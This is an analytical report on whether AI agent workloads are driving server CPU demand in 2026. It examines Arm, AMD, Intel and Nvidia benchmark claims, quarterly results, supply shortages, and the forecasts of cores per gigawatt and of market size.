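In October, Arm published a method for testing CPUs on agent work, developed with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI. Meta and OpenAI are also customers for Arm's AGI CPU. The analyst firm Signal65 compared the AGI CPU with AMD's EPYC 9755 on seven workloads and put its performance per rack at 1.99 times that of the AMD chip. Uko (2026), in *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack*, reports that the rack figure is modelled. The lead per chip was about 20%.

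Most of the difference between the 20% lead and the twofold lead comes from the chips' power use. According to *用AGI CPU切入智能体AI基础设施，Arm押注“机架效率”的胜负手* (彦秋, 2026), the comparison gives both racks the same power limit. To turn a 20% lead into a 99% lead, the Arm rack must hold about 1.66 times as many chips. AMD rates the EPYC 9755 at 500 watts, which is 1.67 times the AGI CPU's 300 watts. The result is plausible for an operator who is short of power, but an operator with a limited budget would also need to know the chips' prices.

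Arm's comparison with the EPYC 9755 also favors its own chip, because the EPYC 9755 belongs to the generation that Venice replaces. AMD says Venice runs 1.7 times as many agents per watt as that generation, according to Techzine. If both companies' figures were right and their tests comparable, Arm's twofold lead would shrink to less than 1.2-fold against Venice. Venice is the fairer comparison, because it and Arm's chip are reaching the market at about the same time. In August, Arm expected commercial shipments to begin within months, and Amir (2026), in *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*, expects AMD to complete the Venice range in 2027.

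Signal65 found that the AGI CPU cut the time to create a sandbox by up to 45% compared with AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965. In the Claude Code tests, starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48% of a task's time, so cutting all of that startup time by 45% would shorten a task by 14 to 22%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because part of the startup time isn't spent creating the sandbox.

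Vera has had more outside testing, though Nvidia kept some control over it. Phoronix ran the first tests at Nvidia's headquarters, on programs Nvidia selected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC* reports that the 88-core Vera was on average 10% faster than AMD's 64-core EPYC 9575F and 55% faster than Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, which was the slowest of the three despite having the most cores.

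AMD responded in June by projecting that a 100-kilowatt rack of Venice chips would do 3.3 times as much work as a rack of Veras. The projection is based on modelled racks, according to a footnote in AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance*. By September the company had a measured result of 2.24 times Vera's performance on SPECrate 2026, a general CPU test, according to TweakTown's *AMD claims its EPYC Venice CPU beats NVIDIA Vera* (2026).

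Venice has that lead with 256 cores to Vera's 88. If the two systems had the same number of chips, each Venice core did only about three quarters as much work as a Vera core. AMD also claims that Venice performs 20% better per core than Vera, so that figure must refer to a version of Venice with fewer cores or to a different test.

Independent results have begun to appear. In November, Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking* found that one Venice model, the EPYC 9686F, outperformed Vera, and that a pair of 256-core chips was up to 93% faster than the previous generation. The same publication made its first attempt at a CPU test for agents in October. *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* (Roach, 2026) describes the test, which needs no GPU.

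Better chips also reduce the number needed for a given amount of agent work. If the AGI CPU does 20% more work than the EPYC 9755, a company that chooses it needs a sixth fewer CPUs to run the same agents.

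## CPU orders, sales and shipments in 2026

Companies bought far more server CPUs in 2026 than in 2025, and Intel could not make enough to fill its orders. This supports Haas's claim that total demand for CPUs is growing. It is weaker evidence that agents caused the growth, or that companies now install more CPUs for each accelerator, because chipmakers combine CPUs with other products in their published figures and disclose little about how buyers use the chips.

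### Orders in the first half of the year

Early in 2026, Meta ordered Nvidia CPUs for servers that contain no GPUs. These CPUs cannot be head nodes, so the order is better evidence for Haas's argument than an ordinary rise in CPU sales. But Meta would need such servers even if nobody used agents, because it also uses them to run Facebook and Instagram, including their databases and advertising.

In March, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said customers had under-forecast their CPU needs. That would explain why so many orders arrived at once. The customers may have underestimated demand from agents, the growth of ordinary cloud services, or both.

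Arm put customer demand for the AGI CPU at $1 billion in March and more than $2 billion in May. It then had to find enough manufacturing capacity, and by September Haas was more confident about supply. In November, Arm said that several customers had placed purchase orders extending into 2027 and that it was adding capacity, 凤凰网 reported.

Arm had still not made a commercial delivery, and the first deliveries had slipped from the end of 2026 to early 2027. The orders therefore reflect what buyers expect to need, and the increase between March and May cannot have come from experience running agents on the chip at scale. Arm will not report chip sales separately until its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in April 2027. The orders are small for this market, since the $2 billion that Arm hopes to collect by March 2028 is less than four weeks of Intel's data center revenue at its latest rate.

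### Third-quarter results

The latest results run to the end of September for Intel and AMD and to October for Nvidia. They come from Martin (2026), *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record But Falls Short*; Kovar (2026), *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*; and Nvidia's announcement. The figures for a year earlier are calculated from the growth rates.

| Company | Data center revenue | A year earlier | Growth | Main products included |
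|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.3 billion | $4.1 billion | 78% | Server CPUs, custom chips |
| AMD | $8.5 billion | $4.3 billion | 97% | Server CPUs, accelerators |
| Nvidia | $107.6 billion | $51.2 billion | 110% | Accelerators, networking equipment, CPUs |

Intel's figure comes closest to pure CPU revenue, but it also covers custom chips that Intel designs for other companies. Revenue from those chips more than doubled, so the rest of the segment, mostly server CPUs, must have grown by less than the segment's overall 78%.

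AMD's data center segment contains both CPUs and accelerators, as TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026) notes. The segment's growth of 57% in the first quarter and 107% in the second is therefore a poor measure of CPU sales growth, and AMD credited both product lines for the first-quarter rise. For the third quarter, Su told analysts that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had each more than doubled. AMD had expected growth of more than 80%. If server CPUs grew by more than 100% and the whole segment by 97%, the rest of the segment, mainly accelerators, grew by less than 97%.

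AMD's CPU sales grew faster than its accelerator sales, as one would expect if Haas were right about the ratio. However, AMD had only just begun to ship its newest accelerator, the MI455X, in volume, and it sells far fewer accelerators than Nvidia.

In the latest quarter, Intel and AMD together took in about 15 cents of data center revenue for every dollar Nvidia took in, down from about 16 cents a year earlier, even with AMD's accelerators counted on the CPU side. By this rough measure, spending on CPUs did not rise relative to spending on accelerators.

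The measure has serious gaps. Nvidia's revenue includes its own CPUs. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the company's newest system, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. That sum covers both CPUs and GPUs. Intel's and AMD's sales also exclude the CPUs that Amazon, Google and Microsoft design for their own data centers. The number of CPUs per accelerator could also have risen while the ratio in dollars fell, if accelerator prices rose faster than CPU prices. Still, Nvidia's sales grew at least as fast as CPU sales, so the CPU boom alone does not prove that the ratio of CPUs to accelerators is rising.

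Arm earns royalties on many of the CPUs missing from this comparison, and its data center royalties doubled from a year earlier. Royalties are better evidence of chips in use than licence fees, which customers may pay years before they turn a design into chips. Hsiao (2026) points out in *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties* that licensing accounted for most of Arm's overall growth. Even royalties can double without the number of chips doubling, because Arm charges more for its newer designs and for compute subsystems.

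Arm also reports that its share of servers at the largest cloud companies rose from 15% in 2024 to more than 50% in 2025, and expects it to pass 60% by the end of 2026. That count includes Nvidia's platforms, in which the CPU usually works as a head node. Arm's share would rise if accelerators sold well or if Amazon replaced Intel chips with its own, even if no one ran agents on the new hardware.

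### More chips, larger chips or higher prices

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, estimates that server CPU shipments will grow by 31% in 2026. That is far below revenue growth at Intel and AMD, although the estimate covers the whole year and the whole industry.

If the industry's CPU revenue grew by 80% and chip shipments grew by 31%, the average price per chip rose by 37%. If the average chip had as many cores as before, buyers got 31% more cores and paid 37% more for each. If it had a third more cores, they got about 75% more cores at almost the old price per core. Haas made his prediction in cores, so the second case would support him much better. A count of the cores sold would show which case is closer to the truth, but shipment estimates are in chips.

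Intel has confirmed that prices rose. Its finance chief, David Zinsner, attributed part of the improvement in its second-quarter profit margin to higher average prices "due to mix and pricing actions" (Tan and Zinsner, 2026, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*). "Mix" means that customers bought a larger share of expensive models. He was describing the whole company, including PC chips.

Zinsner's figures suggest that higher prices and a shift to more expensive models also had a large effect in the data center segment. Its revenue rose by about $1.2 billion between the first and second quarters, and its operating profit rose by about $1 billion. If Intel had only sold more of the same chips at the same prices, the cost of making them would probably have used up much more of the extra revenue. Part of the profit increase came from lower operating expenses and better factory yields (the share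 of chips that work).

Intel's Zinsner forecast "strong double-digit unit growth" for the industry in both 2026 and 2027. Intel benefits when investors believe this, but the forecast is consistent with TrendForce's estimate. Together, they make it unlikely that higher prices alone explain the boom.

### Old servers and new suppliers

Part of the 31% could come from companies replacing old servers, since shipments include every chip sold. Measuring the growth in CPU capacity would require subtracting the servers that companies switched off, and neither the chipmakers' results nor the shipment estimate includes that number.

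Companies that replace old server CPUs usually buy fewer chips than they retire. A company with 1,000 old 32-core CPUs can get the same number of cores from 250 new 128-core ones. Replacement therefore raises shipments only if many companies move their purchases up to the same year. They may have had a reason to do so in 2026, because newer servers do the same work with less power and space, which operators can then use for accelerators. AI would then have caused the purchases without any agent running on the new CPUs.

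The growth in sales to ordinary businesses fits server replacement better than agents. AMD's server sales to these businesses more than doubled, and Su said dozens of companies in financial services, communications, retail and healthcare had bought from AMD for the first time. Yet an executive at a US firm that builds Intel systems said his business customers were not yet building data centers for the kind of agents that need one CPU for every GPU, according to Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*. He is one anonymous source, but he sells servers and had more to gain from saying the opposite. He did expect his customers to run more AI models in their own data centers, which he said would require "way more CPUs".

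AMD also grew partly by taking sales from Intel. A bank that buys its first AMD servers has probably used Intel's until then, so its order adds more to AMD's sales than to the industry's. Customers had a stronger reason to switch while Intel was short of chips. AMD's sales therefore probably grew faster than the CPU market as a whole, and Intel's more slowly.

### Where the CPUs went

More accelerators require more head nodes, which alone could explain much of the rise in shipments. Suppose head nodes made up a fifth of server CPU shipments in 2025 (an invented figure) and doubled in 2026, in line with Nvidia's data center revenue. That would raise total shipments by 20%, almost two thirds of TrendForce's 31% increase, with no change in the number of CPUs per accelerator.

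Su said AMD had won large head-node orders from several of the biggest model developers and cloud companies. OpenAI chose AMD's Turin, the generation before Venice, to work beside the first accelerators it has designed for itself. OpenAI would need these head nodes even if it offered only a chatbot.

Racks of CPUs without accelerators are better evidence for Haas's argument, and AMD now has a design for one, Helion, which holds up to 144 Venice chips. The first Helion systems ship only in the last quarter of 2026, so they contributed nothing to AMD's record third quarter, though customers could already fill racks with ordinary CPU servers. Even a boom in such racks would not prove that agents caused it, because NVIDIA also offers a rack of Vera CPUs for scientific modelling and simulation, which research centers ran on CPUs long before there were agents.

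In 2026 the public learned what buyers used the chips for mostly from the companies selling them. Su said that cloud companies had added AMD servers in the third quarter for "personal and enterprise agents", which she called "quickly becoming the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud". She did not say what share of sales was for agents, and "becoming" suggests that they are not yet the largest use. Cloud companies offer Turin in more than 540 configurations, which customers can use for websites and databases as well as agents. A cloud company can measure how much of its CPU time goes to agents' sandboxes. If Amazon or Microsoft published that share, it would be far better evidence than any chipmaker's results.

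Without such data, it is hard to rule out general cloud growth as the cause, but the best argument against it is how suddenly CPU sales accelerated. Cloud services were also expanding before 2026, yet server CPU sales grew by only 14% a year in that period, according to Bank of America. At that pace, general cloud expansion would explain only a small part of the growth Intel and AMD reported in 2026. Agents could plausibly explain the rest, but so could the doubling of accelerator sales, the price increases, and a wave of server purchases that companies had put off while they spent their budgets on GPUs.

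### How shortages hide demand

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, gave three reasons in October why the company could not keep up with orders. The manufacturing process for some of its latest server chips was still too slow and produced too few working chips. The whole industry was short of advanced substrates, the layered boards that chips are mounted on. An explosion at an Intel factory in Israel had killed two workers and shut the plant, which will reduce shipments of older server CPUs in the fourth quarter.

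Intel's sales understate demand because it cannot make enough chips to meet it. While the shortage lasts, its revenue growth depends mainly on how quickly it can expand production and raise prices. Growth in its data center segment rose from 59% in the second quarter to 78% in the third. Tan credited progress in expanding supply, and the acceleration may be due more to that than to any change in demand.

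Memory is also scarce, and a company that cannot get or afford enough of it may delay buying the whole server. The shortage would hurt operators of agents more than most, since memory ran out long before CPU cores did in the Claude Code tests. A company that has already bought its CPUs may store them until the memory arrives, in which case CPU sales overstate the capacity in use.

CPU makers also compete with accelerator makers for supplies. Shilov reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November. If a supplier can sell the same materials or factory time to either kind of chipmaker, more accelerators can mean fewer CPUs. A low ratio of CPUs to accelerators in 2026 might partly reflect which orders suppliers filled first, and the ratio could rise later as CPU supply catches up.

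### How shortages exaggerate demand

A buyer who needs 10,000 chips and expects to receive half of what it orders has a good reason to order 20,000. The executive Martin interviewed said the largest cloud companies tell suppliers, "I'll take everything you have, what else you got?" He had seen no shortage among his own customers, and suspected that server makers such as Dell had secured enough chips for them. His account of the cloud companies is second-hand, but it fits how one would expect buyers to behave if they feared running out.

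Buyers can also spread their orders across suppliers. Meta ordered CPUs from Nvidia, is the lead customer for Arm's chip and has installed AMD's Helios accelerator racks. These purchases may serve separate needs. But when any supplier might fall short, it makes sense to order from several, so adding up the suppliers' orders may count the same need more than once.

Precautionary orders affect Arm's figures more than Intel's or AMD's, because Intel and AMD report revenue from delivered chips, while Arm has only orders. A customer that has asked for AGI CPUs for late 2027 can still change its plans if its contract allows. Delivered chips can also turn out to be surplus, but the customer has already paid for them.

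Cancelled orders, growing stocks of unused chips and falling prices would be signs that buyers had ordered too much. In October, Intel described similar signs in the PC market, where manufacturers were cutting their stocks because sales had slowed. Intel's server business showed no such weakness, and Tan expected it to continue having trouble meeting demand in future quarters.

Intel plans to invest more than $20 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, which suggests that it expects demand to last. Tan and Zinsner also reported new long-term agreements with customers, which probably make it harder for buyers to withdraw. Intel would lose a great deal if the orders didn't reflect real demand, so its investment is better evidence of what its managers believe than their speeches are. The managers also had a reason to sound confident, because they raised $20 billion from investors in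 August to pay for the expansion.

Analysts asked Su whether customers would have the land and financing for the systems AMD plans to deliver in 2027. She replied that "we know where the GPUs are going", down to the data center, but her answer, as Kovar reports it, did not mention CPUs. Customers can also more easily order extra CPUs as a precaution, because surplus CPUs cost much less than surplus GPUs and a cloud company can usually find other uses for them.

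Some chips sold in 2026 will not serve customers until 2027. Cloud companies began installing Venice in the fourth quarter for services they plan to offer in early 2027. Arm's first deliveries are due at about the same time. If buyers ordered many more CPUs than they needed, the excess would probably become visible during 2027, as these chips come into use and Intel's supply improves.

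## Forecasts of how many CPUs AI data centers will need

At Arm's launch in March 2026, Haas said a one-gigawatt data center had about 30 million CPU cores then and would need at least 120 million for agents. His estimate is per gigawatt, so it is easier to check than a forecast in dollars.

### Where the 120 million comes from

Haas has explained only part of the calculation. According to Arm's transcript, an investor asked him in March how Arm's chip could save up to $10 billion per gigawatt. Haas declined to give "the entire formula" but named three inputs: a cost of roughly $50 billion to build a gigawatt of data center, growth from 30 to 120 million cores, and CPUs that use about half as much power as x86 chips. Because the growth in cores is an input, the formula cannot be used to explain why agents need four times as many.

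Haas's stated reason is that agents work faster and longer than people, The Stack reported after the keynote. That doesn't imply a specific number of cores per gigawatt, but he told investors that "we may be under-calling that number". In June he said the need could more than quadruple at the same power, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology publication.

Arm made a weaker version of the claim on its earnings call for the quarter to March, when it told investors that data centers would need "more than four times today's CPU capacity", according to StatementDog's *ARM Holdings PLC (ARM) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. This figure is not per gigawatt, so it could come true without any change in the ratio of CPUs to accelerators.

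The starting figure of 30 million CPU cores looks sound. The Next Platform estimates that a gigawatt supports 500,000 to 600,000 accelerators, so 30 million cores would give each one 50 to 60. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks have one 88-core CPU for every two GPUs, or 44 cores per GPU. AMD's Helios rack has about 4,600 cores for 72 GPUs, or 64 per GPU, according to slides that AMD (2026) presented in July. So head nodes alone account for roughly the number of cores that Haas says data centers have now.

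Haas's forecast of 120 million cores works out to 200 to 240 cores per accelerator. All current accelerator racks have far fewer than that, so most of the additional cores would have to go into separate CPU racks.

### From cores to chips

The Next Platform assumes about 100 cores per CPU today, so 30 million cores are about 300,000 chips, or roughly one CPU for every two accelerators. It expects future chips to average 120 cores, so the 120 million cores would take a million chips, nearly two per accelerator.

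That ratio depends heavily on which CPU is used. Providing the same number of cores would require about 882,000 of Arm's AGI CPUs, or 1.5 to 1.8 per accelerator. It would require almost 1.4 million of Nvidia's 88-core Vera CPUs, or 2.3 to 2.7 per accelerator, but only 469,000 of AMD's 256-core Venice CPUs, or less than one per accelerator.

Arm's finance chief, Child, told investors that the number of Arm cores per data center chip is growing by about 20% a year, based on customers' past and planned designs. At that rate, a chip would have about 2.5 times as many cores after five years, so a data center could quadruple its cores with only 1.6 times as many chips.

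At the investor session, Harlan Sur, an analyst at J.P. Morgan, mixed up the two units when he referred to a market of "120 million CPU per gigawatt". Haas answered his question without correcting him. At 300 watts each, 120 million AGI CPUs would use 36 gigawatts, not one.

### How much power the extra cores would use

An AGI CPU uses up to 300 watts for 136 cores, so the processors alone would draw up to about 265 megawatts for 120 million cores, more than a quarter of the gigawatt. Arm's air-cooled rack holds 8,160 cores and is rated at 36 kilowatts. About 14,700 of these racks would hold 120 million cores, with a combined rating of about 530 megawatts.

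The rack figure is twice as high because the 60 processors in a rack account for only 18 of its 36 kilowatts. The rest is for memory, storage, network cards, fans and some reserve. According to Arm's transcript, Awad told reporters that a liquid-cooled rack rated at 200 kilowatts, with 45,000 cores, consumes only about 100 kilowatts. But at 300 watts each, the 336 processors in that rack would use 101 kilowatts by themselves, so his figure seems to leave out everything else. The true total for 120 million cores is probably between 265 and 530 megawatts.

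Haas said in the keynote that Arm was trying to put "four times that CPU cores in that same power envelope", The Stack reported. If he meant the power that CPUs use now, Arm's AGI CPU is not nearly efficient enough. By The Next Platform's figures, 30 million cores of Intel's Xeon 6980P use about 117 megawatts. To fit 120 million cores into that, each core would have to use less than one watt, but a core in the AGI CPU uses 2.2 watts.

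If Haas meant a gigawatt for the whole data center, the additional CPUs would have to take power from other equipment. The additional 90 million cores would use about 200 megawatts counting only the chips, or 400 counting the racks. Each accelerator now accounts for 1.7 to 2 kilowatts of the gigawatt, including its share of cooling, networking and head nodes. An operator who made room for the new cores would therefore give up about 20 to 40% of the accelerators, although Haas told Thompson that operators do not want to give up any. There would then be 250 to 400 CPU cores for each remaining accelerator.

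The operator could also keep every accelerator and bring in more electricity. The site would then need 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts and would have 86 to 100 million cores per gigawatt rather than 120 million. Better cooling or more efficient accelerators could also free some power, but operators would probably be tempted to use it for more accelerators.

The $10 billion saving suggests that Arm expects CPUs to use a good deal of the power. If a gigawatt costs $50 billion to build, $10 billion pays for 200 megawatts. Haas said Arm's chips need about half the power of x86 chips, so they would use as much as they save, or about 200 megawatts. This estimate is reconstructed from inputs Haas gave, but it is reasonably close to the 265 megawatts calculated from the chip's rating. The saving also depends on the forecast number of cores. With today's 30 million, the same method gives a saving of about $2.5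 billion.

Futurum, a research and advisory firm, concluded that under Arm's forecast, CPUs would use most of a data center's power and there would be about seven CPU servers for every GPU server. Futurum did not show its calculation, but a simple one gives the same ratio. Each server in an Arm rack has two CPUs with a total of about 272 cores, so 120 million cores fill about 441,000 servers. If each GPU server has eight GPUs, 500,000 GPUs fill 62,500 servers, which gives a ratio of 7.1 to 1.

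Seven CPU servers for every GPU server amounts to only 1.8 CPUs per accelerator, because a GPU server holds four times as many accelerators as a CPU server holds CPUs. The two parts of Futurum's conclusion also can't both be true within one gigawatt. If the CPU racks use 530 megawatts, the other 470 can support only 235,000 to 282,000 accelerators at today's power per accelerator, which would mean 13 to 15 CPU servers for every GPU server instead of seven. Futurum's claim that CPUs would use most of the power is true only if the CPU racks draw nearly their full rated power. The firm suspects that Arm's numbers may reflect Meta's recommendation systems, which choose what users see on its platforms and need many CPUs with or without agents.

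### Eighty million agents per gigawatt

Shi, Shen and Ding allocated 1.5 cores to each of their coding agents. At that rate, 120 million cores would be enough for 80 million agents at once, or 133 to 160 per accelerator. In the *KAIROS* test, one Nvidia H100 served about 17 agents, so each accelerator would have to serve eight or nine times as many to use all those cores.

That might be possible on newer hardware. According to AMD's slides, the MI455X has up to 34 times the token output of the accelerator before it. This is a vendor's best case, and the *KAIROS* test used a model with only 30 billion parameters. Each accelerator would support fewer agents if they used a much larger model. Some of the 120 million cores would also have to serve as head nodes. If today's 30 million cores keep their present jobs, the other 90 million could support 60 million agents, or 100 to 120 per accelerator.

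Operators would also have to keep reserving cores for each agent, even though agents leave them idle most of the time. In a shared pool that was busy half the time, the 17 agents on an H100 needed only about eight cores. At that rate, 120 million cores could support 255 million agents, and each accelerator would have to serve 25 to 30 times as many agents as the H100 did. For coding agents, the forecast therefore holds only if operators reserve cores generously or accelerators improve enormously. Agents that search large document collections use far more CPU time, so a data center full of them could need 120 million cores with much smaller reservations or improvements in accelerators.

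Memory might be the harder condition to meet. In the Claude Code tests, each agent's memory use peaked at 2 to 4 gigabytes. Reserving that much for 80 million agents would take 160 to 320 petabytes per gigawatt. If each accelerator had 432 gigabytes, as an MI455X does, the accelerators would have 216 to 259 petabytes in total. The sandboxes would need about as much memory as the accelerators, though of a cheaper kind. Child told investors that Arm's biggest challenge was memory shortages, rather than finding customers, since the shortages limit how many chips customers can deploy. Haas said at the same session that Arm had allowed for shortages in its numbers.

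The Next Platform cites estimates of 100 to 150 gigawatts of new AI data centers. If all of them had 120 million cores per gigawatt and used them for agents at 1.5 cores each, they could run 8 to 12 billion agents at once, or at least roughly one for every person alive. Demand could reach that level if agents routinely start other agents, as Haas expects, or if companies leave large teams of them running all day, but not if most people use one agent for a few minutes at a time.

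Some of the 120 million cores would do other work, such as running the databases and business applications that agents query. Haas did not say how many cores each use would need, so nobody can compare his forecast with measurements of any one kind of agent.

### What "one to one" means

Bank of America's analysts also expect agents to raise the ratio of CPUs to accelerators, but by less, 凤凰网 reported. They expect it to rise from about one CPU for every two accelerators in inference to nearly one for each accelerator with agents. Their example is a full group of 40 Nvidia racks, which contains 1,152 Rubin GPUs and 576 Vera CPUs in the same racks as the GPUs. A buyer can add up to 512 more CPUs in separate racks, for a total of 1,088, or 0.94 per GPU.

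The ratio is close to one to one in chips, but Vera has relatively few cores. The table compares this group with AMD's rack and Arm's forecast. The figures for AMD's rack are based on an assumed 256 cores per chip, or 18 chips for its 4,600 cores.

| System or forecast | CPUs per accelerator | Cores per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Helios rack | 0.25 | 64 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack | 0.5 | 44 |
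| Nvidia group with all optional CPU racks | 0.94 | 83 |
| Arm's estimate for today, 100-core CPUs | 0.5–0.6 | 50–60 |
| Arm's forecast for agents, 136-core CPUs | 1.5–1.8 | 200–240 |

AMD's rack has half as many CPUs per GPU as Nvidia's but almost 50% more cores per GPU. Switching from Nvidia's rack to AMD's would therefore change both ratios, even if the operator ran no more agents. Arm's forecast differs from Bank of America's, although the two might sound alike. Arm expects 2.4 to 2.9 times as many cores per accelerator as Nvidia's full group provides.

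Forecasters also disagree about the starting point. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, said in June that one head node CPU traditionally managed eight GPUs, according to a transcript from AMD (2026). Futurum gives one CPU for every two or four accelerators in systems built for training. Reaching one CPU per accelerator would be an eightfold increase from Hu's starting point, but only a twofold increase from Bank of America's figure for inference. A large multiplier may therefore be due more to the old server chosen for comparison than to agents.

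Arm told investors that comparable chips sell for just under $2,000 and that its own price would probably be close to that. At that price, the 882,000 chips needed for 120 million cores would cost about $1.8 billion, less than 4% of the $50 billion that Haas says a gigawatt of data center capacity costs. But they would use at least a quarter of the gigawatt's power. An operator could easily afford the CPUs but might not have the electricity to run them, which is probably the main practical obstacle to Haas's forecast.

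Bank of America expects CPUs to take about 10% of a $2.2 trillion market for data center systems in 2030, up from less than 7% in 2024 and 2025. CPUs for AI make up about 8 of those 10 percentage points. The bank expects fewer AI CPUs per accelerator than Arm does, but it expects them to take more than twice the share of spending. The two spending totals do not cover exactly the same things, because the cost of a data center includes more than its computers, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the bank expects CPUs to be much more expensive than Arm does.

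### Market forecasts during 2026

Most other forecasts are in dollars and usually estimate the total addressable market, which is what all suppliers together could sell. These forecasts rose very quickly in 2026.

| Date | Forecaster | Server CPU market | Forecaster's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AMD | $60 billion in 2030 | Sells CPUs and accelerators |
| March 2026 | Arm | Over $100 billion in the year to March 2031 | Sells CPUs, earns royalties |
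| March 2026 | Futurum | $76.6 billion in 2029 | Advises technology companies |
| May 2026 | AMD | Over $120 billion in 2030 | Sells CPUs and accelerators |
| By June 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Up to $200 billion around 2030 | Sells CPUs and accelerators |
| July 2026 | AMD | About $220 billion in 2030 | Sells CPUs and accelerators |
| August 2026 | Bank of America | Over $210 billion in 2030 | Recommends AMD and Nvidia shares |

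AMD raised its forecast nearly fourfold in eight months. All three of its figures are consistent with a market of about $26 billion in 2025, and only the expected growth rate changed. Duprey (2026) reported in *The $120 Billion Growth Driver Sitting Inside AMD’s AI Juggernaut* that the rate was about 18% a year in November and over 35% in May. By July it was over 50%. Su repeated the July figure on AMD's earnings call in August, according to GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year*. Because growth compounds over five years, an error in the yearly rate leads to a much larger error in the 2030 forecast.

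Futurum's forecast ends in 2029, a year earlier than the others, which makes it look more sceptical. The firm expected growth to reach 34.9%, and one more year at that rate would take its $76.6 billion to about $103 billion in 2030, almost the same as Arm's figure from the same week. The forecasts differ more because of when they were made than because of who made them. In March, $100 billion was an ambitious forecast, and Haas recalled in June that people had thought Arm too optimistic. By August, Arm's forecast was about half of the bank's.

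Hu said AMD raised its forecast because, between January and March, businesses began to adopt agents widely, revenue rose at OpenAI and Anthropic, and customers asked for more CPUs. These are good reasons to expect a larger market, but they do not show how much CPU work an agent needs for each unit of accelerator work. AMD raised its forecast without publishing any new measurement of that.

Vivek Arya, the Bank of America analyst who interviewed Hu, asked her why the forecasts were so far apart, and whether everybody expected the same number of chips but assumed different prices. She said AMD did not know how other companies defined the market. Arya had heard people in "the ARM camp" talk of average prices between $3,000 and $5,000, far above the figure Arm gave investors in March. A $100 billion market would be 50 million CPUs a year at $2,000 each, or 25 million at $4,000.

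Hu said about two thirds of AMD's CPU revenue growth in the first half of 2026 came from selling more chips, and the rest from higher average prices. If the same split held until 2030, AMD's forecast of 8.5-fold revenue growth would mean selling roughly four times as many chips at about twice the price.

### How much of the forecast depends on agents

Bank of America divides its $210 billion forecast into about $30 billion for traditional servers and rented cloud servers, $90 billion for head nodes and $90 billion for separate servers that run agents. Only the last part depends directly on Haas's argument that agents need extra CPUs. Without it, the forecast would still be $120 billion, more than four times AMD's estimate for 2025. Agents would also affect demand for head nodes indirectly, because if they use many tokens, companies need more accelerators and so more head nodes.

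Hu expected agents to play a larger role. She agreed with Arya that separate agent servers would make up over half of the market, whatever its eventual size, and said head nodes would grow much faster than traditional servers.

In its July slides, AMD also forecast that accelerator sales would grow from about $200 billion in 2025 to about $1.4 trillion in 2030. By AMD's forecasts, buyers would spend about 16 cents on server CPUs for every dollar spent on accelerators in 2030, up from 13 cents in 2025. If that stayed at 13 cents, the CPU market would still reach about $182 billion. So even in the highest forecast in the table, most of the growth in CPU sales comes from the growth of AI in general.

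This comparison is somewhat unfair to Haas, because most CPUs sold in 2025 had little to do with AI. Hu estimated that CPU sales for traditional servers were $25 to $30 billion that year, about the same as AMD's figure for the whole CPU market. If those sales are still about $30 billion in 2030, as Bank of America expects, AMD's forecast leaves $190 billion for AI head nodes and agents, or about 14 cents for every dollar spent on accelerators. Calculating the increase would require knowing what companies spent on head nodes in 2025. Hu's figures leave almost nothing for them, which cannot be right, since every accelerator server already had a CPU.

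Arm's forecasts imply less spending on CPUs per dollar spent on accelerators than AMD's do. Child showed investors a forecast of about $1 trillion for accelerators and more than $100 billion for data center CPUs in the year to March 2031, or a little over 10 cents for CPUs per dollar for accelerators. Yet Arm also predicts the largest increase in cores per gigawatt. Both forecasts could be true if cores became cheap compared with accelerators, so quadrupling the number of cores would not necessarily quadruple CPUs' share of spending.

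### Arm's own target, and who would supply the chips

Arm expects about $15 billion of revenue from its own chips in the year to March 2031. Child told investors in March that sales would be about $1 billion in the 2028 fiscal year, then roughly double in each of the next two years and perhaps slightly more than double the year after. That would bring sales to little more than $8 billion. To reach $15 billion from $1 billion in three years, sales would have to grow almost 2.5-fold each year. But Arm now hopes to sell $2 billion by March 2028, and three doublings from there would reach $16 billion, so the target fits Child's growth rates better than it did when Arm announced it.

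Arm would need 15% of a $100 billion market to meet this target, but only about 7% of the market AMD forecasts. A larger forecast therefore makes Arm's plan look safer even if nothing changes at Arm. Sur doubted there was room for Arm, arguing that the seven or so companies already designing Arm-based data center CPUs could cover the entire demand. Haas replied that the market was growing and that businesses that never design chips would want to buy them. Skeptics of the forecasts have mostly raised questions like Sur's rather than offering a rival number.

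Bank of America expects Arm-based chips to take about 47% of server CPU revenue in 2030. Chips sold to other companies, such as Nvidia's Vera and Arm's AGI CPU, would account for 38 percentage points of that, and chips that cloud companies design for their own use would account for 9. The bank expects AMD to take 31% and Intel 22%.

Intel prefers a forecast by the market research firm IDC. In his Computex keynote in June, Tan cited IDC's prediction that eight of every ten servers installed through 2030 will use x86 chips, according to *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Delivers Major COMPUTEX 2026 Keynote in Taiwan* (2026). The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because IDC counts servers and the bank counts dollars. But for both to hold in the same year, Arm-based chips would have to bring in about 3.5 times as much revenue per server as x86 chips. That seems high, since Arm expects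 to charge about the same as its x86 competitors.

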